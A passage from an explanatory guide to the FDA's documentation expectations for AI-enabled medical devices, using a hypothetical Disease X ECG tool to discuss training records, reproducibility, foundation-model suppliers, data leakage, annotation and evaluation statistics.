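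Regularisation discourages a network from memorising its training patients. Dropout, for example, switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that it cannot rely on any single pattern. Developers may also stop training early. A large network trained on few patients without regularisation has probably memorised some of them.

Convergence curves show whether training worked, and are probably the most informative part of the training record for a reviewer. They plot the loss after each pass through the data, and the FDA asks for separate curves for the training, tuning and tuning evaluation patients. If both the training and tuning curves fall and then level off, training probably went well. If the training curve keeps falling while the tuning curve turns upward, the model is overfitting, which means it is improving on the patients it was trained on but getting worse on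 others. Two curves that are still falling at the end suggest that the developers stopped training too soon, and large jumps suggest that the learning rate was too high.

Some devices use an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs the software combines. The file then has to describe each model and the rule for combining their outputs, because replacing one model changes the device.

Calibration is the match between scores and real frequencies. Among patients with a calibrated score of 30%, about 30 in 100 have the disease. Calibration matters much more if the software displays a percentage than if, like the Disease X software, it only shows a message. Calibration also depends on how common the disease is. If the Disease X scores were calibrated on patients of whom 20% were sick and a clinic then used them where only 2% were, a score of 50% would correspond to a true chance of about 8%,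 even if sick patients looked the same in both places and so did healthy patients.

The operating point is the threshold at which a score becomes a positive result. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but causes more false alarms. The FDA asks how the manufacturer chose the threshold and how it fits the intended use. A reviewer should also check when the manufacturer chose it, because choosing a threshold after seeing the test results will make those results look better than they are. Some devices let hospitals select from several preset operating points. For those devices, the FDA asks who can change the setting, whether a change applies to one patient or a whole hospital network, and how users can tell which setting is active.

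### A specimen record for Disease X

The FDA's example is a public summary, so it gives almost no technical detail beyond the type of network. The table adds details that the technical file might contain. Entries marked "invented" are illustrative and are not recommended settings.

| Item | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.0.1, released December 2023 | FDA |
| Input | 12-lead resting ECG, 10 seconds, 500 samples a second, machines A to D | FDA |
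| Output | Disease X present, Disease X not likely, or error message | FDA |
| Architecture | Convolutional neural network | FDA |
| Size | 10 convolutional layers, 1.8 million parameters | Invented |
| Pre-processing | Filter keeps 0.5 to 100 Hz; same voltage scale for all patients, so wave height survives | Invented |
| Quality check | Rejects a trace if any lead is missing or flat for over 1 second | Invented |
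| Loss function | Cross-entropy, sick patients weighted 4 to 1 | Invented |
| Optimisation | Adam method, learning rate 0.001, batches of 64 patients | Invented |
| Regularisation | Dropout of 30%; training stops after 10 passes without a lower tuning loss | Invented |
| Convergence | Tuning loss lowest at pass 31; training stopped at pass 41; parameters from pass 31 kept | Invented |
| Training runs | 24 combinations of settings, then 5 runs of the best one with random seeds 1 to 5; sensitivity 85% to 88% on tuning data; seed 3 released | Invented |
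| Ensemble or pre-trained model | None | Invented |
| Calibration | Correction curve fitted on tuning data | Invented |
| Operating point | 0.21 after calibration, fixed before anyone opened the test data | Invented |
| Tuning evaluation result | Sensitivity 87%, specificity 83% | FDA |
| Software and hardware | Python 3.11, PyTorch 2.1, one graphics processor, code revision a41f9c | Invented |

Developers could easily leave out the row on training runs. It shows that they trained 29 networks and released one, so the released network's score on the tuning patients is probably partly due to luck.

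### Could someone else build the model?

Under the FDA's draft, the description should "enable a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". This is a sensible standard because it rules out a two-paragraph account without setting a page count, but the draft does not define "equivalent". Two networks tested on the same 100 sick patients could each miss 16 and so have identical sensitivity. If they missed different patients, as many as 32 would get a different result depending on which network the hospital bought. Similar performance may be enough for a regulator, but an engineer investigating why the device missed a particular patient needs the same network.

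Building that network takes more than the items on the FDA's list, which leaves out the training code, the software library versions and the random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the patients. *Application of deep learning in prognostic prediction of non-small cell lung cancer*, a 2026 review, warns that these choices can substantially change a method's measured performance on the same dataset, and that most studies report neither fixed seeds nor the spread across several runs. Hardware can also affect results, according to *A survey of transformer-based architectures in medical image analysis*. American law requires makers of internet-connected devices to give the FDA an inventory of the devices' software components, but that inventory describes the product and may omit tools that the developers used only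 for training.

Attempts to rebuild published medical models show how much documentation matters. Lu, Wagle and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning for blood glucose prediction*, reviewed 67 papers on models that forecast blood glucose in people with diabetes, of which only 23.9% came with public code. The typical error reported for a 30-minute forecast ranged from under 5 to over 25 milligrams per decilitre. Some of that spread may come from differences in how the papers calculated error. One paper averaged it over the whole half hour instead of measuring it at the end, which tends to give a smaller number because the first few minutes are easier to predict.

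The team then rebuilt eight of the models and tested them on 128 people with type 1 diabetes. The models reproduced well on the dataset used in the original papers, but generalised poorly to two other datasets whose participants managed their diabetes differently. Four of the eight had no public code, which suggests that a good written description can be enough to reproduce a model. However, the sample was favourable because the team deliberately picked papers with strong results and either public code or detailed methods.

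Results can also vary widely on a single dataset. *Applications of machine learning for computer-aided diagnosis of Parkinson’s disease* lists more than 20 studies that tried to detect the disease from the same set of voice recordings from only 31 people. Their reported accuracy ranged from 65.22% to 100%. Both the models and the test methods differed. Some studies split the data once and others did so repeatedly, and the review lists the test method of one study that reached 100% as "not specified".

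Sharing code does not guarantee that others can reproduce a model's results. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) cites an attempt to rerun thousands of notebooks (files that combine code with its results) from biomedical articles, in which only 5.3% ran from start to finish. In drug research, *Critical Artifacts Improve Reproducibility of Protein–Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Models on CASF-2016* found that 17 of 50 models came with everything needed to run them, and nine of those 17 gave the published result. The failures came from confusion over which parameters the authors had released, bugs in pre-processing and incompatible software versions.

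All of this is academic work, and a device manufacturer has its own code and data. But engineers leave and software libraries change, so a company could be unable to retrain its product five years after release. It can check for this risk by asking an engineer who did not work on the model to rebuild it from the file.

### Devices built on another company's model

A manufacturer that builds on a large language model may be unable to fill in most of the training record, because the model is usually a foundation model, which another company has trained for general purposes. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA briefing for its advisers, notes that the datasets are often so large that even the model's developers typically cannot know everything in them. In its draft, the FDA asks any manufacturer that starts from a pre-trained model to specify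 the pre-training dataset and how it obtained the model. A manufacturer that uses a commercial language model will often have to state that the dataset is unknown.

The EU's AI Act gives device makers some help. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose AI models must supply information to companies that build products on them, and this duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Annex XII lists the minimum:

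- the tasks the model is meant for and the acceptable-use policy
- its release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to build it into a product
- information on the training data, where applicable, including their type, origin and curation

This list does not include hyperparameters. The provider must describe its training methods and main design choices in a separate document, which only the authorities can request. It must also publish a summary of its training content. Providers of free, open-source models do not have to supply the Annex XII information unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A device maker that uses an open model can still keep its own copy of the parameters.

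Article 25 may be more useful. It requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply with the Act. However, a small device company will have little bargaining power against a large AI developer, and the EU has postponed Article 25 along with other high-risk rules.

The United States has no equivalent duty. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA raised the idea of a "Foundation Model Device Master File", which a model's developer could choose to send to the agency in confidence. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own submissions without seeing it. In Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA’s Approach to Generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid Bondoc compared this to the system for drugs, where the maker of a gel capsule can give its recipe to the FDA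 and not to the drug company. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, subgroup results and commitments about updates. It would not clear the model for any medical use.

This would help reviewers more than manufacturers, because a company cannot design around a weakness disclosed only to the FDA. An AI developer with little medical business also has no strong reason to take part. So far, this is only an idea. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page for the paper, says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

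The manufacturer remains responsible for the device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, not just the foundation model inside it. The manufacturer should therefore thoroughly document the parts it controls.

Suppose the Disease X company adds a language model that reads a patient's notes and drafts advice on whether to order an echocardiogram. The file should name the exact dated version of the model, because suppliers sometimes sell successive versions under the same name. It should also record settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Two clinicians who enter the same notes may get different advice, and without these details nobody could tell whether that was expected.

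The file should include the exact text of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software sends with every request, along with earlier versions, because a small edit can change what kind of device the software is. If the company replaced "summarise the heart findings" with "state what the doctor should do next", the software would go from informing a decision to directing it, which is riskier according to the FDA's paper.

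Many such products also use retrieval, in which the software searches a set of documents and passes relevant passages to the model. The company would need to list the documents and their editions, because the advice can change when a cardiology society revises its guideline, even if the model stays the same. Some products also have output filters, which block or rewrite certain answers. The company would need to describe what these filters block and provide evidence that they do not block too much. For example, a filter meant to stop the software from recommending drug doses might also delete a warning about a dangerous dose.

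Changes made by the supplier are the hardest to document. The FDA has asked which contract terms and technical controls would let manufacturers detect them. A contract can require the supplier to give advance notice of updates and keep the old version available for a fixed period. The manufacturer could also run the same few hundred test cases every night and investigate if the answers change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the range of oversight the agency is considering for changes, from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. If a change needed authorisation and the supplier withdrew the old version before the FDA granted it, the manufacturer might have to take its device offline.

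### Do the settings matter if the test is good?

One can reasonably argue that reviewers should not spend time on hyperparameters at all. The test on 25,000 patients directly measures how many sick patients the Disease X software misses, which nobody can work out from a learning rate of 0.001. With language models, regulators may have no choice but to rely on tests. Levy Friedman, quoted by MedTech Dive, thinks the field is moving past the point "where you can really see completely under the hood", and the FDA is considering benchmarks for the finished device as part of its review. If testing is good enough for a chatbot that gives medical advice, it is hard to see why reviewers would need the batch sizes for a much simpler ECG network.

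Relying on performance figures assumes that the test is good, and a reviewer partly needs the model description to judge that. A reviewer who knows that the network receives the raw height of each wave will ask whether the test included ECG machines with different voltage settings, while one who doesn't may accept a test on a single machine. Performance figures also cannot show whether the developers chose the operating point before or after they saw the results.

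So the argument seems right about the learning rate, batch size and optimisation method, but wrong about pre-processing, the weights in the loss function, the operating point and the number of training runs. The manufacturer still needs the first group to retrain the model or investigate a fault, and training software can log those values automatically with almost no extra work. They could stay in the technical file, and only the second group would go to the regulator. The FDA's draft, however, calls for both groups.

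## Documenting the training and test data

The FDA wants manufacturers to give the same kinds of information about the patients whose data were used to develop a model as about the patients in its final test, and to justify any differences between the two groups. Most of this falls under data provenance, the record of where data came from, when and how they were collected, and what has been done to them since. Developers have to write this down as they go because they often cannot recover it later.

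### From the patient to the dataset

The Disease X file should name the hospitals in the two networks that supplied development data and give the period of collection. The FDA also asks manufacturers to give every site a unique name and use it consistently. Otherwise, a reviewer cannot tell whether "Site 2" in the training section is the same place as "Site 2" in the test section. The dates matter because if a hospital replaced its ECG machines in 2019, its recordings from before and after the change are in effect two datasets.

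The woman is in the dataset because she met the inclusion rules. The file should list these and the exclusion rules, ideally with the number of patients each rule removed. Suppose the two networks had 400,000 adults with an ECG, and only 30,000 of them had an ultrasound within 30 days. Doctors probably ordered most of those scans because something worried them, so even the healthy people in the dataset are not typical of healthy people in general.

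The file also needs to state the legal basis for using patients' records. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) recommends stating which data protection laws applied, who approved the use of the data and when, and what patients were told about it. Approval for academic research may not cover a commercial product, and a company that discovers this late could have to retrain its model without those patients' data.

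The documentation next covers the machines and protocols, including the make of ECG recorder, its settings, and whether patients were resting or walking about. Developers then clean the data, for instance by removing duplicates and incomplete records. The FDA accepts this for development data if the manufacturer describes it, but wants test data processed only in ways that match what the finished device will do. If someone removed noisy traces from the test set by hand, the score would only reflect how the device performs in a clinic with unusually clean traces.

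Missing values need their own explanation because the absence of a result can be informative. Doctors tend to order a blood test when they suspect a problem, so a model can learn that a patient without a result is probably fine. That pattern would not hold at a hospital that tests everyone. Filling in missing values with estimates hides the pattern from readers, so developers should record in the file how many values they estimated and how.

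Datasets also change after their first release, as hospitals correct diagnoses and patients withdraw consent. The FDA therefore asks about version control. One simple method is to store each version with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one number is altered. If the training log contains the same hash as the stored file, an investigator knows which version the developers used.

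### Reference standards and annotation

The reference standard is the best available truth, which researchers use to judge whether the model's output is right or wrong. For Disease X, it is a heart wall at least 15 millimetres thick on ultrasound. Annotation is the work people do on individual records, such as marking the two edges of the wall on the image. The file has to describe both the reference standard and the annotation, because people can apply a clear definition badly.

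Any reference standard has some uncertainty. Suppose repeated measurements of the same heart wall vary with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. A patient whose wall is really 14.5 millimetres thick would then measure 15 or more, and so count as sick, about 31% of the time. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe this uncertainty and say what they did with unclear or missing results. Leaving out borderline patients makes the test easier than real use.

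If clinicians determine the ground truth, the FDA asks how many there were, what their qualifications were, what grading protocol they followed, what information they saw and how much they disagreed. Blinding is important because a cardiologist who has already seen a suspicious ECG may look harder for a thick heart wall, and the ground truth then partly depends on the same ECG that the model analyzes.

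The percentage of cases on which two readers agree can be misleading. If each finds disease in 20% of patients, they would agree on 68% of patients by chance alone (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 90% observed agreement and 68% agreement expected by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

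The FDA asks about the annotators' expertise and training, how the manufacturer settled disagreements between them, and what it planned to do about mistakes. It recommends that annotators work without knowing each other's decisions. If they discuss each case first, a junior doctor may defer to a senior one, which would make the recorded agreement too high.

Many datasets take their labels from hospital records instead, which is cheaper but introduces other errors. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (2026) examines a dataset of 29,083 chest X-rays in which 6,074 patients had more than one X-ray. Each of these patients had identical labels on all their X-rays, even those from admissions years apart. An X-ray taken long after a patient recovered from pneumonia could therefore still be labeled as pneumonia. The original diagnosis may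 have been correct, so a reader would find the problem only by learning how the labels were assigned to the images.

A label can also measure the wrong thing. Alderman and colleagues cite an algorithm that used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how much care people needed. It underestimated how ill Black patients were, because the health system had spent too little on them.

### How test data leak into the model

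The file should document how the developers split the data into training, tuning and test sets, especially whether they split it by patient or by recording. A day-long heart recording contains roughly 100,000 beats. If a developer shuffles all the beats before splitting them, nearly every patient will appear in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by recognising individual patients.

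Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, took brain scans from 200 people and labelled each person "Alzheimer's" or "healthy" at random, so there was nothing medical to learn. When slices from the same person's scan could appear in both the training and test data, three networks were still about 94% to 96% accurate. When each person's slices stayed in one set, accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing.

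In *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, Racz and Csukly (2026) screened 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Of the 119 evaluations in those papers, 74 had at least one form of leakage, 25 had none and 20 were too poorly described to tell. The median accuracy was 97% for the evaluations with leakage and 86% for those without it.

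That gap could have other causes, so the researchers also ran the same methods both ways on three public datasets. They cut each recording into five- or ten-second pieces. In the leaky version they split the pieces at random, and in the clean version they kept each person's pieces together. The table shows the results for two of the methods.

| Dataset | People | Decision trees, leaky | Decision trees, clean | Pre-trained EEG model, leaky | Pre-trained EEG model, clean |
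|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU | 84 | 95% | 82% | 96% | 83% |
| RepOD | 28 | 97% | 65% | 98% | 73% |
| SU-SZ | 77 | 94% | 65% | 89% | 59% |

On the SU-SZ data, leakage made a pre-trained model look nearly ready for clinical use when it was barely better than guessing, which would give about 50%.

Racz and Csukly also tested a subtler mistake, in which developers use everyone's data to choose the most informative measurements and only then set the test patients aside. This raised accuracy by an average of 8.7 percentage points, even though each person appeared only once. Readers could not detect this mistake from the statement "we split by patient" alone, so developers also need to record the order of the steps.

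Heart data have the same problem. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) tested a published network on a standard collection of heart recordings. The network detected 90.0% of one type of abnormal beat when the beats were split randomly between the training and test sets, but only 9.7% when none of the test patients were in the training set.

The inflation is sometimes much smaller. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, trained four networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 images from 233 patients. Accuracy was only 3 to 5 points higher when the same patients could appear in both the training and test data. That may be because the networks were over 92% accurate on new patients, which left little room for inflation. Even so, one network's average error rate fell from 6.1% to 1.8%, so a buyer relying on the lower figure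 would have expected fewer than a third of the real number of mistakes.

Keeping patients apart does not help if both sides share hospitals or machines. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites Covid-19 models that had learned to recognise hospital-specific marks on chest X-rays instead of lung disease. Only a test at other hospitals is likely to expose this. In a blind challenge on detecting autism from brain scans, which *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* describes, the best entries scored about 0.80 on the organisers' private data and 0.72 at an outside site. (On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

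Developers can also leak information by checking the test results too often, because picking the best of 20 versions inflates the chosen version's score on test data just as it does on tuning data. If all 20 had a true sensitivity of 84% and the test included 100 sick patients, luck would add about 7 percentage points to the best score, provided the versions' errors were unrelated. With the 5,000 sick patients in the Disease X study, it would add about 1 point. Real versions make many of the same errors, so the gain would usually be smaller. In a large study, a few extra checks are therefore probably less harmful than having the same patients or hospitals in both the training and test data.

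### Showing that nobody used the test data

The FDA asks manufacturers to describe the controls that kept test data away from the developers. It also says that test data should generally come from different sites than development data. A statement that the team "held out" the data is weak evidence, since anyone can write it. Better evidence would be a log of everyone who opened the files, plus dated hashes showing that neither the test set nor the finished model changed after the test began.

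A log can show that no one opened the official copy of the test data, but a developer might have another copy from an earlier project. The safest arrangement is for a hospital or an independent laboratory to hold the data, run the model once and send back the results. This costs more and makes errors harder to investigate, so a company might reserve it for the final study.

Using different sites for training and testing does not fully rule out shared patients either. Someone might have an ECG at a training hospital and later have another at a test hospital under a new patient number. The two hospitals can look for matches by comparing coded names and birth dates without revealing patients' identities to the developers. A search for identical files would miss such a patient. Li and Oluwadare found no exact duplicates in their tumour images, but patient overlap was still associated with better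 scores.

### Whom the data represent

A dataset is representative if its patients, machines and clinics resemble those the device is intended for. The FDA asks for the distribution of disease severity, other illnesses, age, sex, race, ethnicity and equipment, and for the types of hospital. It considers a single test site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites or health systems may be appropriate.

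Three sites is a low threshold. Large teaching hospitals in Boston, Chicago and Los Angeles would meet it, though all three might use the same ECG machine and see few rural patients. Knowing how the sites' equipment and patients differ would be more useful than knowing how far apart the sites are.

The FDA also says that a manufacturer testing its device on patients abroad should explain how those patients compare with American patients and how medical practice differs. The agency adds that AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices, because they can be more sensitive to quirks in the data and their users cannot see how they work.

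The patients who get tested can differ a lot between countries, even if hearts produce much the same electrical signals everywhere. If doctors in a country scan anyone with high blood pressure, a dataset from there will contain many mild cases. Where scans are scarce, the sick patients will mostly have advanced disease, which is easier to detect. A foreign manufacturer could address this concern by testing at both foreign and American sites and showing that the results agree.

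Representative data can still include too few people from some groups. Pacific Islanders make up 0.3% of the Disease X study, or 75 people. If a fifth of them have the disease, there are 15 sick patients, and if the device missed one more of them, its sensitivity for the group would fall by almost 7 percentage points. Developers can recruit extra people from small groups, but they then have to report that the sample no longer matches the population.

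Some developers try to fill such gaps with synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real patients. The FDA wants manufacturers to explain fully how they generated the data and why the data suit their purpose. A generator trained on heart traces from 20 Pacific Islanders can produce 2,000 more, but the new traces contain no information about how the rest of the group varies. Alderman and colleagues warn that filling gaps this way, though well meant, can introduce bias. It can also cause leakage if the generator was trained on test patients' data. Synthetic data are especially weak as test data, since a good score may only mean that the model and the generator share assumptions.

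### Datasheets, Healthsheet and STANDING Together

Most formats for documenting datasets go back to *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing their characteristics and limits. A datasheet records why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. In 2022 Negar Rostamzadeh and colleagues adapted the format for health data as the Healthsheet, which gives more attention to topics such as medical equipment, demographic information and labelling.

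Rostamzadeh later contributed to STANDING Together, the project behind the recommendations of Alderman and colleagues. The project began in December 2021 with a review of existing standards and a survey, which produced 30 draft items. The team used the Delphi method, in which participants vote and comment in several rounds and the organisers revise the text between rounds. The first round had 194 participants, including clinicians, data scientists and members of the public, and the second had 106. A third round, with 71 participants, considered a single late addition. Twenty-six people met in Birmingham, England, in June 2023 to settle the final list.

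The online votes eliminated no items, because the organisers would drop one only if at least 75% of voters wanted it out. The Birmingham meeting required 70% support and removed three items, so a small group made the final selection. But the online participants' comments shaped the wording, and the project consulted people in many more countries than a typical expert panel would.

The result is 29 recommendations, of which 18 tell dataset creators what to document and 11 tell developers how to use datasets. The documentation items ask for:

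- a plain-language summary, the dataset's purpose, its funder and how to get access
- the origin of the data, the sampling method and any changes over time
- the groups present and missing, and how often an attribute is "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say"
- known or likely errors, missing data, modifications and biased labels
- legal and ethical approvals, patient involvement and any earlier assessments of bias

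STANDING Together overlaps a lot with the FDA's list but covers the people in the data in more detail. For example, it includes whether patients reported their own ethnicity or a receptionist guessed it. It covers test data in less detail, because a dataset's publisher cannot know how a developer will later split it. A manufacturer would therefore also need the FDA's questions about the independence of the test data.

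The recommendations are voluntary and are not meant to be used as a checklist. A dataset with two pages of documented flaws can look worse than one with none documented, which gives curators a reason to leave flaws out. Alderman and colleagues respond that every dataset has limitations and that readers should count missing information as a limitation too. This advice works only if reviewers and buyers follow it.

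### Reading the Disease X description

The FDA's account of the Disease X data is clearer than many real ones. It defines the disease numerically, gives the study's inclusion rules and breaks both datasets down by age, sex and race. But it is a short public summary, and a reviewer should expect the full submission to answer several more questions.

| Topic | What the training and study descriptions give | What a reviewer should ask |
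|---|---|---|
| Dates | Maximum gap between ECG and ultrasound | In which years did the hospitals collect the data? |
| Exclusions | The study's rules | How many patients did each rule remove? |
| Machines | Shares of four ECG machines in the study | Which machines recorded the training data, and which site used which? |
| Annotation | Ultrasound, 15 mm threshold | Who measured the wall, had they seen the ECG, and how much did readers differ? |
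| Split | 50%, 20% and 30% of the development data | Did each patient stay in one subset? |

The site names are a bigger problem. The training data come from "Hospital A and Hospital B", and the five study sites are called A to E. If A and B are the same hospitals in both lists, about 41% of the test patients came from hospitals that also supplied training data. The FDA describes the datasets as independent, so it probably reused the letters, but it advises others to use unique site names to prevent this confusion. The shares of the five sites also add up to 101%.

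The two race tables are identical to the first decimal place, and so are the proportions of men and women. In a real submission, a reviewer would suspect that someone had pasted the same table twice. The ages differ, with 41% of the study patients aged 70 or older, compared with 25% of the training patients. The FDA asks manufacturers to justify such differences, but these descriptions include no justification.

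Some of the study's exclusions do not match the intended use. The study left out patients with pacemakers, yet the indications for use cover anyone over 22 with a suitable ECG. It also left out patients with no recorded race, although the software does not need that information to read an ECG. If hospitals record race less often for emergency patients, for instance, the study would include too few of them.

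The most serious gap is that both datasets include only patients who had an ultrasound, although the software is supposed to be most useful where heart imaging is hard to get. Patients at a rural clinic may be healthier or sicker than those a hospital doctor sends for a scan, and the manufacturer cannot tell which from these data. To find out, it would have to offer ultrasounds to a sample of ordinary clinic patients, whatever their ECG looked like.

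### Old records, privacy and public datasets

Many older datasets do not record race or ethnicity, and sometimes they omit age too. Discarding them all would waste a lot of useful data. The FDA accepts that some characteristics will be unavailable, provided the manufacturer explains why and justifies using the data anyway. A sensible compromise is to train on the old records but require full demographic information for the test patients, because without it no one can check how the device performs in each group. A model's output may still depend on race even if the training data does not record it, since Alderman and colleagues note that algorithms have inferred race without being trained to do so.

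Privacy law, however, limits how much detail can be kept or published. A common way to anonymise American health records removes all dates except the year and puts everyone aged 90 or over in one group. That can erase the order of two tests in the same year, which the Disease X study depends on. Detailed demographics can also identify people if, for example, a dataset contains only one 34-year-old Pacific Islander with a rare heart condition. Alderman and colleagues suggest publishing totals for each group when individual entries would be risky. Hospitals can also replace dates with the number of days between tests, and names with codes that only they can reverse.

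Those codes are worth keeping because nobody can split the data by patient without them. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) reports that one widely used collection of heart traces has no patient identifiers, so researchers normally treat each recording as a different person. The paper's search for near-identical traces among patients with Wolff-Parkinson-White found no sign of leakage there, but the paper acknowledges that two recordings of one person made years apart might not look alike.

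Public datasets become harder to trace when people combine and repost them. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) studied a popular collection of brain-tumour images in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*. The collection has an official test set of 1,600 images. They could trace only 201 of the test images to an original source that had patient numbers. For 192 of the 201, or 95.5%, the training set contained another image of the same patient.

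Careful developers can still fail to solve this problem when they use such collections. *BrainFusionNet* reported an average accuracy of 98.92% on pooled brain images without patient identifiers. It kept the supplied split, altered images only after splitting, and repeated the test on five different divisions of the training data. But if the same patients appear throughout the collection, all five divisions can have the same leak, so similar results across them are not reassuring.

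A manufacturer could still train on data like these if the licence allows it and the manufacturer states in the file what is unknown. It should not use them for the final test, which requires data from patients it can trace, at hospitals that did not contribute to the public collection.

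## Setting evaluation criteria and reporting test results

The manufacturer has to write down what result would count as success before anyone runs the finished model on the test data. The FDA asks for a protocol, which describes how the study will run, and a statistical analysis plan, which describes how the manufacturer will judge the results.

Setting the criteria before seeing the results matters because a large study nearly always contains at least one favorable result. Suppose the Disease X software had found only 74% of sick patients. Its developers could have moved the threshold, dropped the hospital with the worst results or switched to a different measure. Each change might have a respectable reason, but someone who reads only the final report cannot tell that the developers found the reason after seeing the result. Retrospective studies like this one are especially vulnerable to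 this because the records already exist, so a company can run the analysis first and write the plan afterwards.

The FDA encourages manufacturers to send it their study plans for comment before the study begins. Manufacturers get criticism of the plan, and the FDA has a dated copy, which is good protection against unacknowledged changes later.

### What the plan contains

An endpoint is a measure used to decide whether a study succeeded. The Disease X study had to meet both of its endpoints, sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software flags) and positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who are sick). The lower limit of the 95% confidence interval had to be at least 75% for sensitivity and at least 50% for positive predictive value.

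A confidence interval shows how far luck could have moved a result. For a proportion p measured in n patients, a common approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The software found 84% of 5,000 sick patients, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 85%. With 50 sick patients, the same 84% would have an interval of 74% to 94%, and the device would fail its evaluation criterion. The FDA generally does not accept a main analysis that ignores this uncertainty.

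The plan should also explain where the goals come from. The FDA wants a clinical justification, for example from published research, but its own example includes none. The example's sensitivity goal of 75% looks low, because the older product that the maker uses for comparison has a sensitivity of 82%. In a study this large, a new device with a sensitivity of 77% would meet the goal but miss more patients than the product already on sale.

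The required sample size depends on the goals. If the true sensitivity is 84%, about 175 sick patients give a 90% chance of meeting the first goal. The second goal needs a larger sample because the expected value, 55%, is close to the goal of 50%. It requires about 1,000 positive results, or roughly 3,400 patients at the study's disease rate. The Disease X study is therefore far larger than its endpoints require, and the extra patients mainly make the results for smaller groups more precise.

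The more goals a study has, the more likely it is to meet one by luck. With a 95% interval, a device that sits exactly at a goal has about a 2.5% chance of passing. If it sat exactly at each of 20 unrelated goals, its chance of passing at least one would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of goals. The Disease X study needs no such correction because the software must pass both tests, but a study that counted passing either one as success would need one.

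Under the protocol's blinding rules, the person who measures the heart wall must not know the software's result, and anyone who interprets the software's result must not know the measurement. The protocol also has to account for every patient who entered the study. If the plan changes, the FDA expects the manufacturer to say which changes were major and to justify any test it repeated.

The study should record, preferably automatically, which version of the model produced each result. For example, the Disease X software on sale is version 1.0.1. If the developers had tested version 1.0.0 and then fixed a bug, they would need to describe the difference between the versions and assess whether the old results still hold.

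Traces that the software rejects need a rule too. The FDA suggests a worst-case calculation that treats every rejected case as a mistake. If the quality check had rejected traces from another 250 sick patients, counting them all as missed would lower the sensitivity from 84% to 80% (4,200 out of 5,250), which still meets the goal. With 600 such patients, the sensitivity would be 75% and the lower limit would fall below the goal.

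### The Disease X results

The study sorted its 25,000 patients into four groups.

| | Sick on ultrasound | Healthy on ultrasound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 4,200 true positives | 3,400 false positives | 7,600 |
| Software negative | 800 false negatives | 16,600 true negatives | 17,400 |
| Total | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |

Four measures come directly from the table:

- Sensitivity = true positives / all sick patients = 4,200 / 5,000 = 84%
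- Specificity = true negatives / all healthy patients = 16,600 / 20,000 = 83%
- Positive predictive value = true positives / all positive results = 4,200 / 7,600 = 55.3%
- Negative predictive value = true negatives / all negative results = 16,600 / 17,400 = 95.4%

Sensitivity is the proportion of patients with the condition whom the software correctly identifies, and specificity is the proportion of patients without it whom the software correctly rules out. Positive and negative predictive values are the proportions of positive and negative results that are correct. A clinician with a positive result needs the positive predictive value, because it is not yet known whether the patient has the condition.

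The negative predictive value of 95.4% is high partly because 80% of these patients did not have the disease. A negative result is useful because it lowers a patient's chance of having the disease from 20% to just under 5%, but about 1 in 22 patients with a negative result still has a thick heart wall.

The FDA's example contains an error that a reviewer should catch in a real submission. The table comparing the new software with the older product lists the new software's sensitivity as 87%, but that figure comes from the tuning evaluation, the internal check during development. Sensitivity in the independent test was 84%, so the advantage over the older product's 82% is two percentage points, not five. The older product's interval runs from 78% to 85%, so the two devices may be equally sensitive. A fair comparison would test both on the same patients, as the FDA advises.

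### What happens when the disease is rarer

The FDA assumes in its plain-language summary of the results that 20% of the patients who will use the software have Disease X, the rate among people whose doctors had sent them for a heart scan. A clinic that screens everyone over 22 would probably see a much lower rate.

If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the positive predictive value at any disease rate (prevalence) is

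PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

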